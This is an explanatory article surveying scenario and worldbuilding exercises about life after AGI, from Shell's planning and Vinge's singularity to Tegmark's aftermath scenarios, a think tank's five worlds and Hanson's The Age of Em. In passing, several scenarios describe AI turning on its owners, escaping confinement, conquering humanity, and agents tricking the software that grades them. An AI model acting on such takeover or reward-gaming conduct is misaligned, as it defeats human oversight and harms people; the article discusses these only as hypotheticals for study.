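# Scenario and worldbuilding exercises about life after artificial general intelligence

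## What it means to imagine a world after AGI

Scenario and worldbuilding exercises about life after artificial general intelligence describe in concrete detail how people might live once machines can do most of what human minds do. Think tanks, charities, companies and novelists have made them. Some hold contests, some write dated narratives with alternative endings, some run tabletop games in which officials play governments, and some extrapolate from economics or write stories. The results can look alike but rest on quite different claims, and much of the confusion about them comes from reading one kind as another.

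Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Language models drafted most of the study's text, and people checked it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, uses a stricter definition, under which AI must be at least as good as a human at every task.

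A post-AGI world is a society as it would be once AGI had existed long enough to change it, and the author decides how long that is. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for full automation of labour, which also requires that somebody deploy the machines, was 2116. On those numbers, the machines would exist for nearly seventy years before they took over all the work, and an author describing life "after AGI" has to choose a point in that period.

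Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965 and argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual task, the first one could design better ones. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is a human-level mind that runs very fast, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which is different in kind and can't be produced by speed alone. He suggested that a dog's mind run for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight. Vinge thought that most speculation implicitly assumed the weak sort.

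### Forecasts, scenarios and worldbuilds

The author of a forecast commits to what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date. A scenario describes a course of events, or a state of the world, that its author presents as possible but not necessarily likely. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) uses an older division by Börjeson and colleagues, which sorts scenarios by the question they address: what will happen, what can happen, or how we can reach a specific target. Scenarios of the first kind are forecasts. The second kind are exploratory, and the third are normative, because somebody has to decide that the target is worth reaching.

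A worldbuild does not fit neatly into that scheme. It is a detailed, internally consistent description of an imagined society, including its history, institutions and daily life. The term comes from fiction and film. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre uses Star Wars as an example. In that world, faster-than-light travel is easy and AI better than a human is apparently very hard to build, and viewers who have absorbed these rules would be startled if something from Star Trek turned up. The institute's contest applied worldbuilding to our own world in 2045.

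Take one idea about 2045, that paid work has become a minority pursuit in France, and write it four ways:

- As a forecast: "There is a 30 per cent chance that in 2045 fewer than half of French adults under 65 will hold a paid job."
- As an exploratory scenario: "If AI systems come to do most work more cheaply than people while the state still lives mainly off taxes on wages, France in 2045 could have few workers and an empty treasury."
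- As a normative scenario: "In 2045 nobody in France should need a job in order to live well, and to get there parliament would have to move taxes from wages to computing power during the 2030s."
- As a worldbuild: "On a wet Tuesday in 2045 Inès, who has never had a job, walks to the town hall in Limoges to argue about the computing dividend, while her grandmother, who drove a bus for thirty years, still wakes at five."

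Each of these sentences has to be challenged differently. Anyone with the French labour statistics can score the forecast in 2046, although a single forecast at 30 per cent is almost no evidence of the forecaster's skill, and judging that would take a long run of them. The exploratory sentence is conditional, so it could be sound even if nothing of the kind ever happens. To refute it, a critic has to show that the "then" does not follow from the "if", perhaps because people go on paying for human teachers and nurses long after machines can do those jobs. A reader can dispute the normative sentence by rejecting the goal or by doubting that the route leads there. Inès's world is best judged by whether it is coherent, including who pays the dividend and why the town still needs a meeting about it, and by whether anyone would want to live in it.

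A recommendation, such as "Parliament should tax computing power from 2030", is different again. It might follow from the normative sentence, but only with the extra premise that the tax would bring about the result, and Inès's wet Tuesday is no evidence for that premise. Published work often mixes these categories. *AI 2027*, for instance, is a forecast in the form of a story.

### From nuclear war to oil to AI

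Scenario planning began with nuclear weapons. In the late 1940s, Herman Kahn, then a young defence analyst at RAND, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use them, according to strategy+business. Kahn did not think anyone could predict the future, but he thought people could plan for it better, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*. A similar practice developed in France around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history of scenario planning at Royal Dutch Shell by two former Shell staff, the two schools then diverged, with the Americans attaching likelihoods to outcomes and the French caring more about what ought to happen.

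Shell made the method famous. In 1965 the oil company introduced a computer-driven system for planning its cash flow six years ahead. The system got a lot wrong even over that period, and executives shut it down in the early 1970s. Also in 1965, the company assigned Ted Newland, a veteran employee, to think about the future. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* recounts that from 1967 his group's long-term studies drew on the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had founded in 1961. Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor, joined Newland around 1971. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) repeats Wack's complaint that forecasts tend to be wrong exactly when a company needs them most. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they do fine until something big changes.

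Newland and Wack did not assign probabilities, as the Americans did, or name a preferred future, as the French did. They asked only that each story be plausible. Wilkinson and Kupers argue against good and bad futures because "there is nothing to learn in heaven, and no one wants to visit hell." Much of the recent work on AI, by contrast, deliberately asks for good futures. When Shell's planners offered three stories, managers picked the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 the planners usually offered two.

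In January 1973 the team issued six scenarios, including one in which oil prices spiked and producer governments nationalised the industry. The Arab oil embargo came later that year and gave rise to the legend of Shell's foresight. But the team had several chances to be right, with six scenarios in January and two more nine months later. Still, Wilkinson and Kupers report that the 1973 scenarios together ruled out business as usual, and that judgement held up. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the scenario archives in Oxford, is much more sceptical. Newland's group was not alone in worrying about oil supply, since Shell's head had warned the British prime minister about Middle Eastern reserves in 1971. Shell also passed the early scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to OPEC, the producers' cartel. On this reading the scenarios were partly a means of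 influence, and pictures of the future published by AI companies or advocacy groups may be too.

AI researchers took up the method late. Barnett and colleagues searched the main computing society's digital library for papers published from January 2015 to January 2025 and found 59 that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. These averaged two a year up to 2020, then reached 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Twenty-one were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later. The search covered only academic computing, so it left out the think tanks and charities that produced most of the well-known AI scenarios, but their timing was probably similar.

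### Can anyone see past superintelligence?

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, argued in his 1993 essay that trying to imagine a world after AGI is hopeless. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and called its arrival a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had felt the difficulty first. They used to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future" only decades ahead.

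Vinge's reasoning starts with speed. Animals adapt at roughly the speed of natural selection, because every trial has to happen in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Superhuman minds would be faster still, and would use some of that speed to build better minds. But speed alone would not make the future impossible to foresee, because a world could change very quickly under rules we understand well. It would become impossible to foresee only with strong superhumanity. Vinge imagined minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves, and that grow or shrink to suit the problem. He wrote that our ideas of good and evil assume separate, stable selves who communicate through a narrow channel. Most economics and nearly every novel arguably assume the same.

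In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept of the singularity. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Hanson objected that any mind capable of general thought can understand a higher mind in outline, if slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. He retreated to the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and "less knowable" than in the past, though his intuition still favoured the stronger one. Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but later complained that the concept now seemed to amount to little more than big changes when superhumans arrive.

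In the email debate that followed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney gave the best illustration of what survives. People like to say that we would be to superintelligence as insects are to us. Finney replied that insects get by. A butterfly has a crude model of the world, but it works well enough for the butterfly to avoid large animals, including people with nets, without knowing that people collect butterflies.

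The standard reply to Vinge is now that some constraints bind any agent, however intelligent, so we can make conditional statements about a world even if we could not follow its inhabitants in conversation. The plainest constraints are physical. Computers need energy and give off heat, and no message can travel faster than light. Vinge agreed that some clearly stated goals would stay out of reach for anyone. Scarcity is another constraint. However rich a society gets, its coastline is limited, and some rule has to settle who lives there. Competition also supports conditional statements. For example, if many independent AI systems compete for the same electricity, those that use much of it for anything other than competing will tend to lose ground to those that do not.

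The reply works up to a point, but each of these statements depends on an assumption that the constraint alone cannot establish. A single dominant AI or an effective treaty would end the competition, and the conclusion about electricity would no longer hold. The conclusions are also rather thin, as in the butterfly example. They may tell you that somebody will have to ration the coastline, but not what the people living there talk about at dinner. The reply therefore does more for exploratory scenarios than for worldbuilds, which need that kind of detail, and Vinge's mild claim still has some force for worldbuilds.

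### What an exercise can yield

Vinge never stopped writing scenarios himself. In his 1998 answers he imagined a future in which the singularity fails to arrive because the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same small improvement, and a thousandfold increase would add only about ten of them. He did not claim that this was true, but he wanted to know how people could tell early on which future they were in. He decided that a good sign would be how they built very large systems. He would bet on stagnation if they kept to deterministic software engineering, but thought the singularity was more likely if they turned to unpredictable methods closer to biology. Developers now train the leading AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so the second sign has appeared, though it does not prove that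 the singularity will follow.

One result of such an exercise is a possibility that was missing from the list, along with something to watch for. Shell's planners got both in 1971 and 1972, when they sketched a world in which oil-producing countries would find it in their interest to cut output. The company's usual outlook had production rising indefinitely.

Imagining a world after AGI also means dealing with contradictions. Aguirre pointed out that the Future of Life Institute was asking entrants for a world that had AGI but was otherwise not very different from today's, and that these two demands were in tension. He left it to the entrants to explain how both could hold. Anyone who tries to do this soon notices which institutions they have been taking for granted.

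Describing a future can also show which choices need to be made early. Backcasting means starting from a future you want and working backwards to the steps that would lead there, some of which have deadlines. In the French example, a state that waits until wages have disappeared has already lost the revenue it needed for the change.

An exercise can also reveal what people want. Readers can identify what they dislike in a page about an ordinary day without work more easily than in a general promise of abundance. Anna Yelizarova, Aguirre's colleague, expected agreement on a desirable future to be "a huge, huge challenge", and gave that as a reason to hear from as many kinds of people as possible.

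These exercises do not show how likely any future is. Authors choose scenarios for what they teach rather than drawing them at random from all possible futures, so a scenario's inclusion means only that it deserves thought. Ten scenarios of collapse and one of prosperity do not make collapse ten times as likely. A scenario that contradicts itself has a probability of zero, but ruling it out does not establish how likely the others are. The early choices depend on a goal that somebody picked, and preferences reflect the people who hold them, so neither is evidence of what will happen. Adding uncertain details makes a scenario less likely. Twenty independent details, each 90 per cent likely, all come true together only about 12 times in a hundred. Aguirre acknowledged that we will not end up living in the world we imagine.

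Planners can do quite a lot without knowing how likely each scenario is. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they want governments to use AGI forecasts in much the same way, to structure scenarios. That seems right for deciding what to think about, but it is less help to a finance ministry that can afford to prepare for only two of nine futures. The ministry needs some estimate of the odds, and it will have to get that from a source other than the scenarios.

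## Sorting the possible outcomes: typologies and scenario matrices

The number of futures in a scenario exercise depends more on the method used than on anything known about AI. Some authors list the kinds of world they can think of. Others cross two big uncertainties to make a grid of four, or set out many uncertainties and work through the combinations. A finance ministry that can prepare for only two of nine futures is therefore relying on a count that could as easily have been four or several hundred.

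### Lists of types

The best-known list comes from *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. One chapter describes twelve "aftermath" scenarios for the next 10,000 years. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) condenses them into a quick guide. In these scenarios, "uploads" are people whose minds run as software.

| Scenario | What happens | Superintelligence? | People? | Who is in control |
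|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | People, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist thanks to property rights | Yes | Yes | Mostly machines |
| Benevolent Dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Yes | Yes | The AI |
| Egalitarian Utopia | People, cyborgs and uploads share wealth without private property | No | Yes | People |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence stops anyone from building another and otherwise interferes little | Yes | Yes | People, up to a limit |
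| Protector God | A hidden AI looks after people who feel they are in charge | Yes | Yes | The AI, discreetly |
| Enslaved God | People confine a superintelligence and use what it produces | Yes | Yes | Its keepers |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity | Yes | No | AI |
| Descendants | AIs replace people, who see them as worthy heirs | Yes | No | AI |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people, who hate it | Yes | Yes | The AI |
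| 1984 | A surveillance state bans the research | No | Yes | The state |
| Reversion | People go back to a simpler technology | No | Yes | People |
| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself off first | No | No | Nobody |

The twelve worlds can mostly be sorted by whether superintelligence exists and whether people do. Six have both, three have only people, two have only superintelligence, and Self-destruction has neither. The six with both also differ in who is in control. The remaining differences are in how people fare, and people can be safe without being happy. In both Benevolent Dictator and Zookeeper, an AI is in charge and keeps people safe, but most people in the first approve of the arrangement and those in the second are miserable. Conquerors and Descendants both end with no people, and they differ mainly in whether the last people minded that outcome.

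The types overlap more than a numbered list suggests. Innovation Vista's summary of the book puts Gatekeeper among the worlds where something prevents superintelligence, which is reasonable because that is the gatekeeper's purpose. But the gatekeeper is itself a superintelligence, so its world belongs equally among those where superintelligence exists. The same summary puts Zookeeper with the friendly AIs, although the people it keeps in the zoo would presumably not consider it friendly.

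Tegmark's list also omits the possibility that superintelligence turns out to be too hard to build. In his four worlds without it, people have banned it, renounced it, lost the incentive to build it or died first. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, has a shorter list that includes this case, called AI-Fizzle, but is less detailed elsewhere. Its Singularia, where AIs act like benevolent gods and give people unlimited abundance, covers both Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator and his Protector God. Those two scenarios differ in whether people know who rules them, so a reader who cares about that would want them kept separate.

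Tegmark meant his list as a set of futures to choose from. The chapter ends with a section called "What Do You Want?", and in the IEEE Spectrum interview *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, he complained about people who ask what will happen in the future. In the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* (2017), readers chose the world they would prefer, and the institute posted a running tally. Anyone who found the page could vote, so the tally reflects the preferences of people already interested in the subject, not those of the public. The labels probably influenced the votes too. "Enslaved God" sounds immoral, but the same arrangement might do well if it were called "AI under human control".

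Jim Dator, who taught futures studies at the University of Hawaii, sorted the stories people tell about the future into four types: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. Discipline means that people put some overriding value, such as survival or faith, ahead of growth, while transformation means that technology or a spiritual change has altered what it is to be human. Dator wanted groups to take all four equally seriously. This is probably the most useful part of his scheme, since people left to themselves tend to skip the futures they find dull or unpleasant.

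Tegmark's twelve scenarios are spread unevenly across Dator's categories. Reversion, 1984 and probably Gatekeeper are discipline, Self-destruction is collapse, and most of the rest are transformation. None is continued growth, because Tegmark includes no scenario in which AI disappoints and life goes on much as before. Conquerors doesn't fit any single category, because it is a transformation for the AIs and a collapse for everybody else.

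### Crossing two uncertainties

To make a two-by-two matrix, a group lists the forces that could shape the outcome and picks the two that matter most and are hardest to predict. It then defines two extremes for each force and combines them to get four quadrants. The group names each quadrant and writes a story for it.

Suppose the group picks how fast AI improves once it reaches human level and how fast the economy takes it up. Sarma and colleagues treat these as separate disputes among experts, calling them takeoff and diffusion. The four worlds could have names like these:

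| | The economy adopts AI slowly | The economy adopts AI quickly |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves suddenly | Sealed Lab: superintelligence exists in a few buildings, and outsiders hardly notice | Flood: machines take over most work within a few years |
| AI improves gradually | Long Refit: firms and schools adapt over decades | Steady Boom: each modest advance spreads at once, and the changes add up |

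Both columns have some historical support. Sarma and colleagues report that American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across the sector. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, though signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory.

The grid only works if the two axes can vary independently, which depends on how the group defines them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, defines takeoff as the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, and a fast one lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Sealed Lab makes sense under Bostrom's definition but is hard even to describe under Christiano's, because a takeoff that left the economy unchanged would not count as one.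 Even under Bostrom's definition, experts disagree about whether that outcome is possible. Sarma and colleagues write that people who expect a gradual takeoff generally think capability and adoption will move together, while those who expect a rapid one think they could diverge.

Now change the axes. Ask whether a few firms or nearly everyone will own the best systems, and whether those systems will do what their owners intend. This gives four quite different worlds:

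- Company Town, where a few firms own obedient machines.
- Cottage Industry, where everyone has obedient machines.
- Palace Coup, where the machines of a few firms turn on their owners.
- Weeds, where badly behaved AI is everywhere and belongs to nobody in particular.

The first grid would help a finance ministry guess how long it can go on taxing wages, and the second would help it work out whom to tax afterwards. A world in 2045 where one firm has an obedient superintelligence but sells hardly any of its work is Sealed Lab on the first grid and Company Town on the second. If the firm starts selling, the world moves to Flood on the first grid but stays in Company Town on the second.

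Any future has to fall somewhere on such a grid, so the four types are formally exclusive and exhaustive, but that doesn't make them good types. A moderately fast takeoff with patchy adoption, for example, would fall near the centre, where all four stories are slightly wrong. Uncertainties left off the axes also remain open. If nine yes-or-no questions matter and the grid shows two, each quadrant contains 128 different worlds.

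### The morphological box

The morphological box, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky championed, keeps more of the questions in view. The analyst lists several parameters and a few values for each, and a scenario is one value from every list. Take five parameters for a world after AGI:

- How far AI gets: it stalls short of AGI, it reaches AGI, or it reaches superintelligence.
- Who runs the best systems: nearly anyone, a few firms, or a state.
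- How most people get their income: wages, a public dividend from the machines, or their own capital.
- How open the technology is: published, licensed, or secret.
- How the great powers get on: under a treaty, as rivals, or at war.

Five parameters with three values each give 243 combinations. That is too many stories to read, so the analyst looks for pairs of values that cannot coexist. If AI stalls short of AGI, it is unlikely to generate enough income for most people to live on a public dividend. Ruling out that pair removes 27 worlds, because the other three parameters can still take any of their values. Secrecy is also incompatible with nearly anyone being able to run the best systems. That pair appears in 27 worlds too, but three of them have already been removed, so 192 remain.

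Checking values in pairs takes much less work than checking every combination. Five parameters with three values each have 90 pairs of values to check. Ten such parameters have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs. However, a pairwise check misses contradictions that arise only among three values together. It also doesn't distinguish awkward pairs from impossible ones, a problem that cross-impact balance analysis tries to address by scoring how strongly each value favours or hinders the others.

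Even a strict analyst usually has far too many worlds left and must use judgement to pick a handful. That choice determines most of what readers see.

### How one think tank got to five worlds

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that works mainly on European policy, has published an unusually full account of how it did this. Its staff began in August 2024 with 25 candidate parameters that could change major decisions. They cut these to nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, and made each a yes-or-no question:

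- Can AI agents reliably carry out common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Could AI speed up AI research at least threefold?
- Do the guardrails on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to keep AI aligned once people can no longer judge its work?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
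- Can anyone download a very large model, trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to win the race?
- Have at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, made a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced AI?

Nine such questions give 512 combinations, and the centre published four rules for discarding some of them. One removes worlds with an arms race but no automated AI research, because the staff thought governments would not escalate over anything less. Another removes worlds that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead, unless there is a treaty. The other two rules concern relevance. One reflects the staff's view that unsolved alignment matters less where AI research is not automated. The other excludes the possibility that powerful downloadable models do no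 great harm. The staff say they excluded it for policy relevance and to keep the number of worlds manageable, "not because it is unlikely".

Together the four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The staff discussed these and grouped them into about ten storylines, so judgement narrowed the set more than the rules did. The written rules also appear to contain two slips. The explanation about downloadable models excludes the harmless case, but the notation beside it excludes the case where guardrails fail, which is close to what happens in one of the published endings. A "narrow" American lead means less than a year in the list of parameters but at least a year in the rule that uses it. The total is 210 on either reading, and the slips probably changed nothing, but only because people chose the worlds themselves and used the box as an aid to thinking.

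The centre then received comments from twenty outside experts from academia, civil society and government, excluding people directly employed in the industry. The staff had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some of the experts said rival powers might settle into a long standoff, so the staff wrote both endings. The experts included members of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, and of Convergence Analysis, which runs its own scenario programme. If this study and theirs describe similar futures, the agreement is not independent confirmation.

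The result, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, appeared in July 2025 with five worlds and two endings for each.

| World | What sets it apart | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Larger models stop paying off, and small, cheap ones spread | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | Capable agents still need human oversight, and a few American firms dominate | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
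| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | State-backed American and Chinese efforts compete | Multipolar World; Hot War |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

In The Plateau, for example, developers run out of good data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, stakes everything on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. If the run disappoints, the outcome is A Bright Winter, in which AI shares collapse but people keep using existing tools and gradually get more out of them. If the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download. Researchers strip out its safeguards that December, and a wave of automated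 hacking follows.

One of the two endings of The Plateau happens because progress did not plateau. The early dates were also wrong, since Özcan and colleagues had progress flattening by late 2026, but the leading systems improved rapidly throughout that year. A later plateau could still lead to something like either ending, which is an advantage scenario types have over dated stories.

Özcan and colleagues start from nine questions and then place the finished worlds on a chart with two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development. They admit that the axes are not precisely defined and that the positions are approximate. The chart is useful to readers, but it brings back the limits of the two-by-two grid. The staff also dropped job loss as a parameter, because it follows largely from how autonomous AI becomes, and chose not to explore everyday disruption at length. As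 a result, the five worlds differ mainly in what developers and governments do. Readers learn little about daily life in any of them, which is a bigger loss for anyone interested in life after AGI.

The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods for its scenarios but decided against it. The study's summary page, *The future of AI*, describes them as plausible and diverse starting points for policy. The study includes graphs of training computation, with initial growth rates from 2.5-fold a year in The Plateau to 3.5-fold in Take-off, but the staff fitted these numbers to the stories, so they illustrate the scenarios and can't serve as evidence for them.

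### Worlds that change type

A typology is easiest to use when its worlds are stable, and many of these are not. Tegmark's chapter covers 10,000 years. If the surveillance state in the 1984 scenario had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. Enslaved God has the same problem, since a single escape would end the arrangement. Extinction is different because it is permanent. Over a long enough period, societies tend to end up in worlds they cannot leave, so several of Tegmark's twelve look more like stages on the way to others.

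Most of the centre's scenarios end around 2029, and Loss of Control runs to 2032. The staff note that Unstable Pause could come to resemble Arms Race or Take-off as competition resumes. This is adequate for a government planning the next few years, but it means that the endings, like those of *AI 2027*, describe branching points rather than settled societies.

Types can also coexist. One country could live under strict licensing while its neighbour lived off a few giant firms, and a village of people who had renounced the technology could sit between them. Calling the whole world "Big AI" or "Diplomacy" would hide that arrangement, along with the trade, migration and quarrels that would probably dominate its politics. Sarma and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they sort experts into three camps:

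- Scaling maximalists expect larger versions of today's systems to reach AGI soon.
- Paradigm-shift advocates think it will take new ideas.
- Economic sceptics doubt that AGI would quickly transform the economy.

The sceptics differ from the other camps on a separate dimension, so someone could expect AGI by 2030 and still expect offices to look much the same in 2040. The review acknowledges that the camps are ideal types and that real people hold a mix of these views.

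The review gives scenario analysis only a short passage in an appendix, but it finds five gaps in the evidence needed to tell which world is approaching. Small teams build the influential forecasting models, with little systematic outside checking. Nobody can score forecasts of AGI until it arrives, so forecasters have to be judged on nearer milestones. Benchmarks stop being useful faster than researchers replace them. No model with tested parameters links AI capabilities to changes in society, and there are no real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains.

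The most serious problem for typologies is the missing link between capability and social change. An analyst who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2035 still could not choose between Sealed Lab and Flood. Better indicators would help more with the other axis. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking the share of AI research that AI systems substantially automate. If it passed 50 per cent, they say, planners who had assumed long timelines would have to reconsider. But they advise against treating any threshold as an automatic trigger. AI systems have already passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks that researchers designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much.

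## Extrapolating from social science: The Age of Em and its successors

Economists have tried to deduce the missing link between AI capability and social change. They assume that a certain technology exists, apply the standard findings of economics and the other social sciences, and work out what kind of society would follow. People who build a scenario matrix can choose its endings, but economists using this method have to accept an unwelcome conclusion unless somebody finds a false premise or a bad step. This makes their scenarios unusually easy to dispute, and many people have disputed them.

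The most ambitious example is Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016). Hanson, who had questioned Vinge's singularity in 1998, describes a world dominated by "ems", short for brain emulations. Engineers make an em by scanning a particular person's brain and running a model with the same connections on a fast computer. The em starts with that person's memories and habits, and can do that person's job.

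In principle the method needs only one assumption. Hanson makes at least four:

- Ems are cheap to make, easy to copy, and able to run at different speeds.
- Nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, beyond a limited set of tweaks.
- When ems arrive, other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities.
- Markets are mostly competitive and lightly regulated.

From there, Hanson applies mainstream physics, economics and sociology to topics ranging from cooling pipes to swearing. When he can't determine a number from the evidence, he picks the most likely value or the one that is simplest to analyse.

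### Wages, clans and monthly doubling

Raising and educating a human accountant takes about twenty years. Once one em has learned accountancy, anyone with spare hardware can run a copy almost at once. Suppose that human accountants earn $40 an hour and that the hardware, power and cooling for an em accountant cost $5 an hour. Suppose also that each time the number of accountants quadruples, an hour of accountancy becomes worth half as much, because the most valuable work is already done.

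| Accountants | Hourly wage | What a new copy earns above its running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $40 | $35 |
| 4,000 | $20 | $15 |
| 16,000 | $10 | $5 |
| 64,000 | $5 | nothing |

As long as a new copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody will make one. Copying stops when there are 64,000 accountants and the wage has fallen to $5. Human accountants then have to accept $5 or find something else to do. If the price of hardware then halves, the wage halves again and the number of accountants rises to 256,000.

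Hanson himself expects only that almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost, which in this example means anything up to $20. The fall also depends on competition between copies of different people. If only one accountant had ever agreed to a scan, her copies could all hold out for $40, so Hanson dates the fall to a time when ems of about 1,000 different people are looking for work. He calls the resulting wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink to near subsistence when population can outgrow output. Bryan Caplan, an economist who disliked most of the book, accepted this step. He wrote on Econlib, an economics website, that the Malthusian model had failed for centuries to describe human beings but would finally hold once people could copy minds like software.

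Copying also lets employers be choosy. If a copy of the best accountant costs no more to run than a copy of the tenth best, few firms will want the tenth best. Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people. All the copies of one person form a clan, which goes by a single name, such as John. Members of a clan trust one another more than family members do today, and the big clans discriminate against those with few copies.

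Growth speeds up in *The Age of Em* because factories can make workers as well as machines. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, puts the present doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years. Hanson settles on one month for the em economy, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year. One of his two estimates starts from a 3D printer that can print about half its own parts in three days. If the other parts took as long to make, the printer could copy itself in a week. If they took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks. The other estimate assumes that the next jump in growth will be about as large as the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. On Econlib, Caplan called both estimates astoundingly weak. He thought a real economy would face hundreds of bottlenecks that the printer example doesn't reveal,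 and he would have been amazed if ems even doubled the current growth rate. He seems right that the evidence is thin, since two earlier jumps are a very small sample and the printer estimate leaves out steps such as mining the metal.

Ems can pay to think faster, at a cost roughly proportional to their speed. Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times faster than a person. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react, so this em takes a tenth of a millisecond, in which light can make a round trip of 30 kilometres. Two such ems can therefore meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other, which is one reason they crowd into a few dense cities. The em economy doubles every month, but a month feels like about 83 years to a typical em, so it experiences slower economic growth than we do.

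Hanson's later inferences rely on weaker reasoning. He expects ems to be married, religious and good at getting up in the morning, because productive people today tend to be. He expects them to care more about honour and hierarchy than about leisure, because poor farming societies did. Those are correlations among people who have bodies, parents and one life each, and nobody knows whether they would hold for an em with thousands of copies. Musgrave (2016) points out in a review that all our evidence about human societies comes from the past. Each uncertain detail also makes the whole scenario less likely, and *The Age of Em* has hundreds of them. But the details don't all depend on one another. The 15-kilometre limit, for example, doesn't depend on whether ems are religious.

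### The critics and Hanson's replies

Even sympathetic readers worried about the assumption that ems would come before other human-level AI. It rests on human intelligence being so complicated that engineers could copy a brain long before they understood one, and Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) puts this among the most uncertain parts of the scenario. Hanson argued for the assumption on the grounds that other AI had been progressing slowly. When the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander also questioned it, Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that he claimed expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next big change, and less on whether they would be. This is a reasonable defence of a conditional scenario, but it makes the book much less interesting as a forecast.

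Other critics accepted ems but doubted that they would stay humanlike. Hanson infers what ems would do from what people do, yet he also says that employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, in which case most of the book's social detail would be wrong. Alexander thought employers would go further and use drugs and mental tweaks until ems no longer fell in love at all.

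Hanson replied that human habits survive because they are useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and people who build friendships at work often do better than those who only finish their tasks. He expected employers to repair and reuse such traits. That is plausible for small changes in the first years. But a commenter on the reply pointed out that any firm would prefer an em that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power, and that one successful tweak could spread across an industry through copying. The competition that pushes wages down to the cost of hardware would also reward anyone who could remove the parts of a mind that use the most processing power. Hanson's detailed social predictions therefore depend on his assumption that nobody can redesign brains.

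Laws might also restrain the competition. Caplan suggested that even zoning could slow growth. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying, and he includes laws against copying among the variations on his main scenario, but he thinks enforcing them would require a level of surveillance that is hard to manage. His growth rate makes a treaty look hopeless, because a city with a thousandth of the world's output that broke the treaty and doubled its output every month would match everyone else within ten months. If Caplan is right about bottlenecks, a cheating city would gain far less, and a treaty would be much easier to keep.

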